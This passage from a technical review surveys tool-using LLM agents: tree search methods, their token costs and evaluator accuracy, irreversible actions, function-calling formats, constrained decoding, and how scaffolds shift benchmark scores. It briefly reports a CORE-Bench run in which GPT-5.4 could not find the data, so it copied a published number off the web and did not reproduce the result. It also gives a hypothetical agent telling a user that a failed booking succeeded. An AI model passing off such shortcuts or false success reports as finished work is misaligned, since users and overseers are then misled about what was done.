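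ChatGPT could complete many of those instructions with DFSDT, though. At least 19% of all instructions failed with repeated ReAct but passed with DFSDT. When ReAct starts again, the model gets the same context as before and tends to make the same choices. DFSDT adds the model's earlier attempts to the context, along with an instruction to try something else, which makes different choices more likely. Shinn and colleagues saw a similar pattern on HotpotQA, where none of their baseline agents solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first.

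DFSDT asks the model for a different branch and also keeps the good early calls, which leaves more of the budget for the rest of the task. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects. Running repeated ReAct with a list of earlier failures in the prompt would help separate them.

The grading may also favour the search. ChatGPT judged the results and agreed with human graders on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions. Under the grading rules, an agent could pass by giving up if it had tried all the tools extensively and found nothing useful. An agent that explores more branches is more likely to meet that condition. Qin and colleagues also found gains from DFSDT with several other models, but not with models that couldn't make the calls at all.

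### LATS and ToolChain*

DFSDT stays on a branch until the model abandons it. Other methods score the branches and move to whichever looks best. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, LATS, based on Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs also use.

LATS starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child s with the highest value of

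UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

where V(s) is the estimated value of the child, N(s) is how often the search has visited it, N(p) is how often it has visited the parent p, and w sets how much to favour less-visited branches. At the end of the path, the model proposes several next calls (usually five), and the scaffold runs them. The model then scores each result. LATS combines this score with how often the model proposed the same call, and continues along the best branch until the attempt ends with a reward r. It then updates every node on the path:

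V(s) ← [V(s)(N(s) − 1) + r] / N(s)

where N(s) now includes the latest visit. V(s) is thus a running average of the rewards from attempts through that node. After a failure, the model also writes a critique, as in Reflexion.

Suppose a parent has 10 visits and w is 0.5. Child A has a value of 0.6 from eight visits, and child B has a value of 0.4 from two. Their UCT scores are 0.87 and 0.94, so the search tries B, which has the lower value but fewer visits. If that attempt fails with r = 0, B's value drops to (0.4 × 2 + 0) / 3 = 0.27 and its UCT score to 0.71. The search then returns to A.

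Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions. All methods that sampled repeatedly could make up to 50 attempts, and the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 | 38% |
| Reflexion | 51% |
| LATS | 63% |
| LATS without critiques | 58% |
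| LATS without the model's scores | 37% |

Fifty attempts with ReAct gained only 6 points over one attempt, and 250 attempts reached 42%. The pattern is the same as in the ToolLLM test, but more extreme. The model's scores account for nearly all of the gain from LATS, since the search did no better than repeated ReAct without them. The scores alone wouldn't be enough for a real user, however, because the agent would have no correct answer to check each attempt against.

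Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, used A* search, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a graph. Their method, ToolChain*, always expands the unexplored node n with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the calls so far and h(n) is the estimated cost of finishing. A call costs less if the plan so far resembles successful plans in memory and if the model proposes that call often when sampled several times. For h(n), the method looks at where similar calls appeared in past plans. It also has the model imagine the rest of the plan, and lowers the estimate if few steps remain.

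Suppose one branch has a cost so far (g) of 0.6 and an estimated remaining cost (h) of 0.5, while another has 0.3 and 0.9. The search expands the first branch because its total is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for the second. If the next call there adds 0.4 to g and lowers h by only 0.1, the total rises to 1.4 and the search switches to the second branch. Unlike LATS, it doesn't have to follow a branch to the end before evaluating it.

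On four of the tools in Xu and colleagues' ToolBench, ToolChain* averaged 68.5% with GPT-3.5 and 74.7% with GPT-4, compared with 59.3% and 69.6% for ReAct and 64.8% and 72.1% for a Monte Carlo search. Its lead over both methods was smaller with GPT-4. ToolChain* also added successful plans to its memory during the test, so later tasks could benefit from earlier ones. This required some way to identify which plans had succeeded.

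### What a search costs

*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counted the tokens that ReAct and DFSDT used on two sets of 200 tasks from ToolLLM's benchmark.

| Model and task set | ReAct success (%) | DFSDT success (%) | ReAct tokens | DFSDT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first set | 54.0 | 69.5 | 15,032 | 37,328 |
| GPT-3.5, second set | 55.0 | 67.5 | 16,270 | 45,443 |
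| DeepSeek, first set | 40.0 | 55.0 | 17,815 | 47,382 |
| DeepSeek, second set | 41.0 | 54.0 | 17,211 | 49,095 |

The paper describes the average gain as about 31 percentage points, but the table shows 14. The larger figure appears to be the relative gain. A rise from 40% to 55%, for example, is 15 percentage points but a relative gain of 37.5%. The search used 2.5 to 2.9 times as many tokens. It also raised the share of cases in which DeepSeek called nonexistent tools from less than 1% to between 17% and 19%.

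In *Smurfs* (2024), Chen, Liang and Wang found a similar trade-off on a version of the benchmark with stored tool results, which keeps the tools from changing between tests. DFSDT raised GPT-3.5's pass rate from 44.4% to 55.4% but used 3.2 times as many tokens. They identified three weaknesses in DFSDT: a weak model may retry the tool that just failed or backtrack too far, the long history fills the context with irrelevant text, and the model often stops after solving only part of the request.

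Their own system split each request into parts and gave each model call only the relevant history. It also replaced the model's judgment about backtracking with a rule that removes a failed tool from the list and goes back a step when the list is empty. The system passed 57.4% of tasks with 8,096 tokens per request, compared with DFSDT's 20,714, so much of DFSDT's token use was avoidable.

Simple retries can match elaborate agents when failures are easy to detect. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compared agents on HumanEval by cost as well as accuracy, running each one five times. One baseline, called "warming", retries with GPT-4 and adds a little more randomness each time. It averaged 93.2% and cost $2.45 for all 164 problems. Zhou and colleagues had reported 92.7% for LATS with GPT-4, but LATS was especially expensive in the cost comparison. HumanEval is well suited to retrying because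 the problems are short and a program can run tests on each attempt.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

LATS lost nearly all of its advantage without the model's scores. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how accurate such scores need to be. They used CodeLlama-13B, an open model, to write database queries and programs for math problems. They then compared three ways to use an evaluator's scores:

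- re-ranking, which generates five complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score
- iterative correction, which revises the best solution for up to 10 rounds
- tree search, which scores partial solutions and extends the best one

To control the evaluator's accuracy, they built an artificial one that looked up the correct answer, then reversed its score a chosen fraction of the time. When the evaluator was accurate 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction. At 90%, tree search began to beat them. Iterative correction was mostly no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect.

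A rough calculation suggests why a search needs such an accurate evaluator. If the search has to make five correct choices in a row, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time will guide it correctly on 0.8⁵ = 33% of tasks, and one that is right 90% of the time will do so on 59%. Re-ranking relies on the evaluator only once. A search that can return to an abandoned branch will do better than these figures, but each return takes time.

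Real evaluators were mostly not accurate enough. Given one correct and one wrong solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database queries and 94% of the time on the math problems. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Giving the evaluators the results of running the programs raised their accuracy by up to 30 points on queries and 8 on math. Even then, tree search did barely better than re-ranking and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

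Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search missed 25 queries in the harder set that iterative correction got right. In 12 of these cases, the search picked the wrong branch from several with equal scores. This can happen early on, when every branch scores zero because none has led to a correct program yet.

### Search on longer tasks and newer models

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Tool-Bench*, tested search on much longer tasks. They gave an agent 61 tools and 15 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In each competition, the agent had to load and clean data, fit a model, and submit predictions, which typically takes 20 or more tool calls. They ran each method ten times per competition, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini because newer models cost too much for that many runs.

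LATS cost 10.5 times as much as ReAct, and both scored near zero. As trajectories grew longer, the model's scores became inconsistent, and the search often preferred failed branches to successful ones. (This version of LATS left out the part of the score based on repeated proposals.)

The researchers then replaced the model's scores with checks written in ordinary code, such as whether the data still had missing values. In a test of six competitions with GPT-4.1-mini, the median share of runs that produced a valid result rose from 35% with LATS to 70%. Another version split the task into stages and showed the agent only the tools for the current stage. With GPT-4o, this version's median position on the competition leaderboards was 16.5 percentile points above ReAct's and 9.9 above LATS's.

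Some of this gain comes from the researchers' knowledge of how to do such tasks, since they wrote the stages and checked which tools belonged to each. None of the search methods beat a ReAct agent that wrote code, ran it, and fixed the errors. That agent had more freedom than the others, but it also got a reliable error message whenever its code failed.

Search did much better in *ToolGate* (2026), where Liu, Peng and colleagues tested newer models on ToolLLM's benchmark and on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks with real online services. The table gives average success rates in percent over three groups of tasks from each benchmark.

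| Method | GPT-5.2, ToolLLM tasks | GPT-5.2, MCP-Universe | DeepSeek V3.2, ToolLLM tasks | DeepSeek V3.2, MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 62.3 | 36.0 | 51.9 | 25.6 |
| DFSDT | 69.7 | 38.3 | 57.3 | 27.8 |
| LATS | 84.6 | 49.2 | 75.2 | 32.0 |
| ToolChain* | 87.3 | 51.5 | 77.4 | 34.2 |
| ToolGate | 90.1 | 57.0 | 80.9 | 38.0 |

DFSDT's advantage over ReAct has shrunk from 28 points with ChatGPT in 2023 to 7 with GPT-5.2. On MCP-Universe, the advantage is about two points for both models. LATS and ToolChain* still gain a lot, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal compute, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

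LATS's failure on the Kaggle tasks doesn't necessarily contradict these results. The ToolLLM tasks take about four to seven calls, so an evaluator has less text to process and makes fewer judgments that could misdirect the search. GPT-5.2 is also probably a better evaluator than GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues' method, ToolGate, adds two checks to every tool. Before a call, a program checks that the agent has the information the tool requires. After the call, the program checks the result and discards it if, for example, it is empty. With GPT-5.2, dropping only the check before calls lowered the MCP-Universe average from 57.0% to 52.5%, and dropping only the check on results lowered it to 46.2%. Without either check, ToolGate scored 37.6%, slightly below DFSDT. Most of its advantage over DFSDT therefore came from detecting failures better.

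### Actions that can't be undone

A scaffold can return a model to an earlier step by deleting the later text from its context. Zhou and colleagues build on this, and deleting the text is enough for a task that involves only reading or reasoning. But deleting the text of a tool call doesn't undo what the call did. If an agent books the Maple room, finds that it has no projector, and backtracks to choose the Oak room, the Maple room stays booked unless the agent cancels it.

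Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. LATS is especially risky with such actions because it tries several calls at each step to find the best one. With a payment tool, it could make five payments in a single step. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the computation it requires. Their experiments avoid the problem because the games reset, the web shop is simulated, and searching Wikipedia doesn't change it.

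Developers can create the same conditions for some real tasks. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, each branch stores its own versions of the data and models, so a bad call on one branch can't damage another. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files. For actions that affect other people, a scaffold can let the agent search freely with read-only tools and run the final call only once, perhaps after a person approves it.

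The timing of a check also matters. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls. It stopped 17.6% before they could run and do harm, often because the agent had invented a value such as an identifier, and rejected the other 11.8% only after seeing their results. Discarding a bad result keeps it out of the agent's later reasoning but doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

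## Dependence on the model's function-calling skill

ToolGate rejects bad calls, which can raise an agent's success rate because enough of the agent's other calls work. These checks would not help a model that never writes a usable call. Demonstrations, ReAct and tree search have the same limitation, so how much they help depends partly on how well the model already makes function calls.

### The parts of function calling

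According to *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), a model has to choose a function from the list in its prompt, write the call in valid syntax, and give each argument the right value. It also has to decide beforehand whether it needs a tool, and afterwards read the result and use it.

When a user asks for the Maple room on 4 March, a model can go wrong at several stages. It might say that the room is booked without calling any tool. It might call `find_room` and mistake the room identifier it returns for a booking confirmation. It might swap the day and month. Or it might make a correct call, get the reply that someone else has the room, and still tell the user that the booking succeeded. A parser wouldn't catch these mistakes, because none of them breaks the format.

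*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of this skill. Its scoring program turns each call into a syntax tree and compares the function and arguments with the expected ones, so it can grade calls to thousands of functions without running them. The benchmark also includes requests that need no tool and tasks with many steps. The best models did very well on single-turn calls, but memory, changing circumstances and long tasks remained difficult.

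Such scores depend on what the grader counts as correct. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of calls that BFCL rejected although they fit the schema. One used a permitted value that wasn't the expected default, and another left out an optional argument. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) uses a looser test that gives half the credit for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a booking with the day and month reversed could get full marks.

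### How a model learns to make calls

Developers usually teach function calling by fine-tuning a model on trajectories, each containing a tool list, a request, the calls that handled it and the results. Training raises the probability of each token in those calls, as it does with any other text.

The examples often come from a stronger model. To build their training set, Qin and colleagues picked a few functions at a time and had ChatGPT write requests that would need them. ChatGPT then tried to carry out the requests using DFSDT, and the researchers kept only the attempts that passed. This left 126,486 pairs of a request and a working sequence of calls.

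A smaller training set can focus on one behavior. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 7,000 trajectories and favored those in which the agent improved over several turns, for example by fixing its own code after an error.

### Enforcing the format with constrained decoding

A developer can also enforce the call format while the model is writing, without any training. In constrained decoding, software compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, which specifies what may come next at each point in the call. Before the model picks a token, the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, as Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, explain. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

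q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u)

for tokens in A, and zero for all others.

Suppose the model is about to write a tool's name (treated here as one token). It gives a probability of 0.6 to `book_room`, 0.3 to `reserve_room` and 0.1 to `find_room`, but there is no tool called `book_room`. Removing that name raises `reserve_room` to 0.75 and `find_room` to 0.25, so the model will usually pick the right tool, `reserve_room`.

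But suppose the user asks a legal question that no tool can answer, and the schema lets the model decline by writing "None". The model assigns a probability of 0.8 to starting an explanation in prose, 0.05 to "None" and 0.15 to the two tools together. The schema forbids prose, so "None" rises to 0.25 and the tools to 0.75. The model therefore calls a tool three times out of four, when it would probably have declined without the schema.

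In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), constrained decoding raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1% by eliminating format errors. But on another benchmark, it lowered the reliability score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it led the model to name a tool when none was suitable.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured the trade-off in three small Qwen3 models. Each request came with ten tools and the option "None", and half of the requests had no suitable tool. For the smallest model in English, restricting a one-line answer to the permitted names raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. The amount of probability the restriction removed predicted the damage only above about 0.48. In 698 cases the restriction turned a wrong answer into a correct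 refusal, but 545 of these had contained no readable answer before, so the restriction had repaired the output without improving the model's judgment.

Constrained decoding doesn't improve accuracy for models that already write valid calls. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models tested always produced the right format on BFCL, and constrained decoding changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

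A badly placed constraint can even disable tool use. Li and colleagues gave an agent tools and required its answers to fit a JSON schema. Several open-weight models stopped calling tools, although tool calling and schema-constrained output each worked separately. The schema did not allow the tag that opens a tool call, so the decoder gave that tag a probability of zero. The researchers restored the calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to the final response.

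### Calls in text, JSON and code

A model can call tools by writing text that a program parses, such as `search[Apple Remote]`, by making native calls in JSON, or by writing code that calls the tools as functions. To check 20 meeting rooms, an agent using JSON has to write 20 calls, while an agent using code can write one loop.

Wang and colleagues compared the three formats on 17 models. In the first test, the model had to write a single call, so code gained no advantage from being able to use loops. The second test had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The model saw no demonstrations and had at most ten turns. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

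| Model | One call: code | One call: JSON | One call: text | Several tools: code | Several tools: JSON | Several tools: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 38.1 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lemur-70B | 58.6 | 46.6 | 56.1 | 13.4 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Claude Instant | 75.2 | 64.9 | 73.2 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

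The same Llama-2-13B model succeeded more than four times as often when it called tools in code rather than JSON. Wang and colleagues think this is because open models had seen far more code than JSON calls in training. They suspect that companies such as OpenAI had trained their models specifically on JSON, which would explain why GPT-4 did best with JSON on single calls. On tasks that needed several tools, GPT-4 scored 20.7 points higher with code than with the next best format. Llama-2-13B got more than a third of single calls right with code, but solved none of the longer tasks in any format.

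Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison with 14 recent models on 309 BFCL tasks. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON. The margins of error are 4 to 6 points.

| Model | JSON (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 79.3 | 55.0 |
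| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with code because of a trivial mistake. They wrote the two characters "\n" where the script needed a line break, so Python couldn't run scripts longer than one line. Patel and colleagues describe these three as older models and conclude that the results follow model generations. But GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't have the problem, so the skill seems to depend on the details of each model's training.

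The JSON column is also odd, since GPT-4o beat GPT-5.6-Sol by almost ten points. This isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o is better at using tools, because BFCL requires a match with an expected call, and a stronger model may lose points by filling in an optional argument differently.

Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop native calls when a task needed about 70 at once, but it made all 100 when it could write code. But on longer office tasks, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that calling tools through code had the lowest success rate of the interfaces it tested. One program may have to coordinate several calls and handle any that fail partway through.

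For small models, the choice between plain-text and native tool calls can make a large difference. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B used up its allowed calls on 61% of table tasks when it wrote them as plain text, but on only 8% with the native interface. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on these tasks rose from 46% to 63% with the same switch. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) takes the opposite approach and has the model write YES or NO beside each tool's name, arguing that a rigid format adds another demand to a task that already has several.

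### Models that tree search couldn't help

Qin and colleagues also tested DFSDT on models with very different levels of skill. The table shows average pass rates over six groups of instructions.

| Model | ReAct (%) | DFSDT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 26.6 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | 24.6 |
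| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 13.9 |

Vicuna and Alpaca are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for general conversation. Qin and colleagues tried many prompts, but neither model completed a single instruction. The researchers conclude that the conversational training hadn't covered tool use.

DFSDT can't work around this problem because its own controls are function calls. A model that can't write a call can't backtrack or submit an answer, even if it has one.

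Search helped the other four models, but their gains were not in proportion to their ReAct scores. As a share of the instructions each model had failed with ReAct, the net gain was only 17% for Claude-2, which had done the worst of the four with ReAct. It was 32% for both text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, and 41% for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT graded all the results, including its own. Its grading errors make small differences between models unreliable, but they can't plausibly explain a pass rate of zero for two models.

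However, the low scores may understate what some models could do with a different prompt. Claude-2 solved 54.9% of Wang and colleagues' longer tasks when it wrote its calls as code. Those were different tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Qin and colleagues' prompt suited Claude-2 badly. LLaMA-30B failed every home-search task in Xu and colleagues' tests until its prompt included demonstrations.

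These models all date from 2022 or 2023. None of the 14 newer models that Patel and colleagues tested resembles Vicuna. Even the weakest with JSON calls, GPT-5-nano, got 66.7% of the BFCL tasks right.

ReAct came last among the four basic prompts on the smaller PaLM models (8 billion and 62 billion parameters), which may be a milder version of the same problem. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples in the prompt. Trouble with calls can't be the whole explanation, because the Act prompt needs the same calls and did better. Fine-tuning on just 3,000 successful trajectories moved ReAct from last place to first.

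### How errors add up over a long task

Even a small error rate matters when a task needs many calls. If each call is valid 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance of ten valid calls in a row is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Now let the scaffold detect each invalid call and give the model one retry, with the same independent 95% chance. Both tries fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so the chance of getting through all ten calls is

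(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ = 0.975

or about 98%. In general, if a call is valid with probability v, and the scaffold allows r retries for each of n calls, the chance is

[1 − (1 − v)^(r+1)]^n

A model with v = 0.5 would need eight retries per call to reach the same 98%. With v = 0, the result is zero for any number of retries, as happened with Vicuna and Alpaca.

Retries help less if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose half of the 5% of calls that fail would fail every time, for instance because the model misunderstands one parameter. One retry then raises the chance of completing ten calls to only about 77%. The calculation also covers only invalid calls, which a parser can detect.

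In *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents with ordinary tools made a median of 14 calls per task on one of two office-work benchmarks, and 93.3% of those calls reported success. If failures were independent, an agent would complete 14 calls without a failure only 38% of the time. Most agents would therefore have to recover from at least one failed call, which a ReAct loop lets them do by showing them the error.

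### A prompt that stopped capable models from calling tools

A model can also have the skill and fail to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models call tools only when they need them. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, which a model can do from memory. A hard one might be to multiply two very large numbers or to answer a question about an invented organization that appears only in the tool's database.

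With a neutral prompt, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then tried a ReAct-style prompt that told the model to reason, before acting, about whether it needed a tool. The table shows the effect on 2,250 test tasks.

| Model | Neutral prompt (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 47.9 |
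| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.0 |

The Llama models generated text announcing a tool call but didn't produce a valid one. Llama-3.3-70B went from 4,377 calls to none. It scored 47.9%, below the 53% it scored on a slightly larger set of tasks when it had to answer directly without tools, presumably because it announced calls instead of answering. Qwen3-14B also made fewer calls, 1,589 instead of 2,211, but it still made them when they were needed and lost less than two points.

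Sun and colleagues checked whether the models' internal activity contained information about which tasks needed a tool, even though their calls didn't reflect it. They first made each model answer every task without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute, at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. They used 900 tasks to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the labels.

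On the test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, with 0.93 and 0.94 for the two Llama models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Within each difficulty level, the AUROC stayed at 0.85 or higher for both Llama models, so the probe wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

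The result shows that the information was available before the model began to write. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that information, because the probe had to be trained on labeled examples to read it. The probe also covers only the first part of function calling, the decision whether to call. The thousands of calls the Llama models made with the neutral prompt are the evidence that they could do the rest.

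In another test, when the probe predicted that a task needed a tool, the scaffold started the model's response with the opening characters of a call, and the model wrote the rest. At the setting that favored tools most, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.9%, about the same as with the neutral prompt. It scored only 69.2% when the response started with a sentence saying that it needed a tool, because the model often ignored the sentence. The test shows that the model could complete a call once the scaffold had started it. It doesn't directly show that a forced opening would repair the prompt that failed, because the test left out the reasoning step.

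In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in small Qwen2.5 models. A probe could identify almost perfectly which requests needed a tool, yet the model failed to call one in over 80% of those cases. Without changing the weights, the researchers added a vector to one layer's hidden states that pushed them toward or away from a tool call, depending on the probe's output. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut the rate of unnecessary calls from 15% to 5%.

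The neutral prompt showed that Llama-3.3-70B could call tools, though its results with the reasoning prompt alone might have suggested otherwise. Qin and colleagues found no prompt that worked for Vicuna, which is better evidence that the skill was missing. But they didn't look at hidden states or force the opening of a call, either of which could have helped show whether Vicuna was unable to write a call or just didn't start one.

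## How far scaffolds move scores when the model is fixed

One badly chosen prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 35 points because it stopped the model from calling tools. This case is extreme, since few developers would keep a scaffold that lowered scores so much. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared more realistic scaffolds by running the same models on the same tasks in each. Some found gaps of 30 or 40 points between scaffolds, and others found almost none.

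### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one of the more careful comparisons, with hypotheses and analysis registered before the data came in. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from the easiest of its three levels and 86 from the middle one, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

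- ReAct, the usual loop of reasoning and tool calls
- planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and then judges the answer and accepts it or sends it back
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

The table gives accuracy in percent at the middle level, with failed runs counted as wrong. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds, calculated before rounding.

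| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

The paper's headline gap for Opus is larger, at 28 points, because some runs crashed. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all those that didn't were on Claude models. Most of these crashed after Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the client software didn't recognize. This error affected 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs and none of its ReAct runs. Excluding those 43 runs raises Opus's planner-actor-rater score to 83.7%.

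If all 43 unfinished runs would have failed anyway, the gap is 14 points, and if all would have succeeded, it is 31. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded at the same rate as the runs that finished. That rate may be too high, because the error tended to occur after the scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, and runs long enough to need trimming probably involved harder questions.

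The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. Starace therefore treats only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as clean. Opus's scores on those two differ by only 4 points, or 1 without the crashed runs, so the tools could explain most of its large gap. But the order of work clearly mattered for some models. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it.

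GPT-5.5's gap may be due to chance. Even if all three scaffolds were equally good, random variation would usually make the best score higher than the worst. A direct comparison of GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 13.2 points, which includes zero.

Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A separate planning step probably helps a model more when it can't reason first, so the gaps between scaffolds might be smaller in normal use. Similarly, ReAct's thoughts added less once models reasoned by default.

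### Gaps of more than 30 points

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public index that runs models in more than one scaffold and reports accuracy and cost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites some of its results on a short version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. With the same change of scaffold, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

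SWE-Agent was built for this kind of work. According to Guo and colleagues, it was the first system to show that redesigning the commands a model can use and the feedback it gets could substantially raise SWE-bench scores. A 2026 analysis of the leaderboard by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explains that in HAL's scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. So these gaps are between scores with a specialized set of tools and scores with a general one.

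A model's score can also differ widely between two general scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models tested in the standardized scaffold differed by at most 4.9 points.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a 44-point gap and read the transcripts to find out why. In their benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce a result. The table shows percent accuracy on the 39 tasks.

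| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| OpenCode | 84.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9 | 89.7 | 92.3 |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Reasoning settings differ between some model-scaffold pairs, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across all the agents, reading the figure worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

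In one CORE-Agent run, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so the input folder looked empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6 found similarly broken links in the same scaffold, but it recreated them and ran the code. At least some of the 44 points therefore came from a fault in the scaffold that one model repaired and the other didn't.

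### A benchmark where the scaffold hardly mattered

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed about two-thirds of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 that remained. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool for shell commands and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that time limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and, in parentheses, the number solved out of 51 especially hard ones.

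| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

For GLM and Kimi, the choice of scaffold changed the total score by less than two points, partly because a model that already solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve. Inkling had more room, and its best and worst scaffolds were 7.5 points apart on the full set and 22 points apart on the hard tasks.

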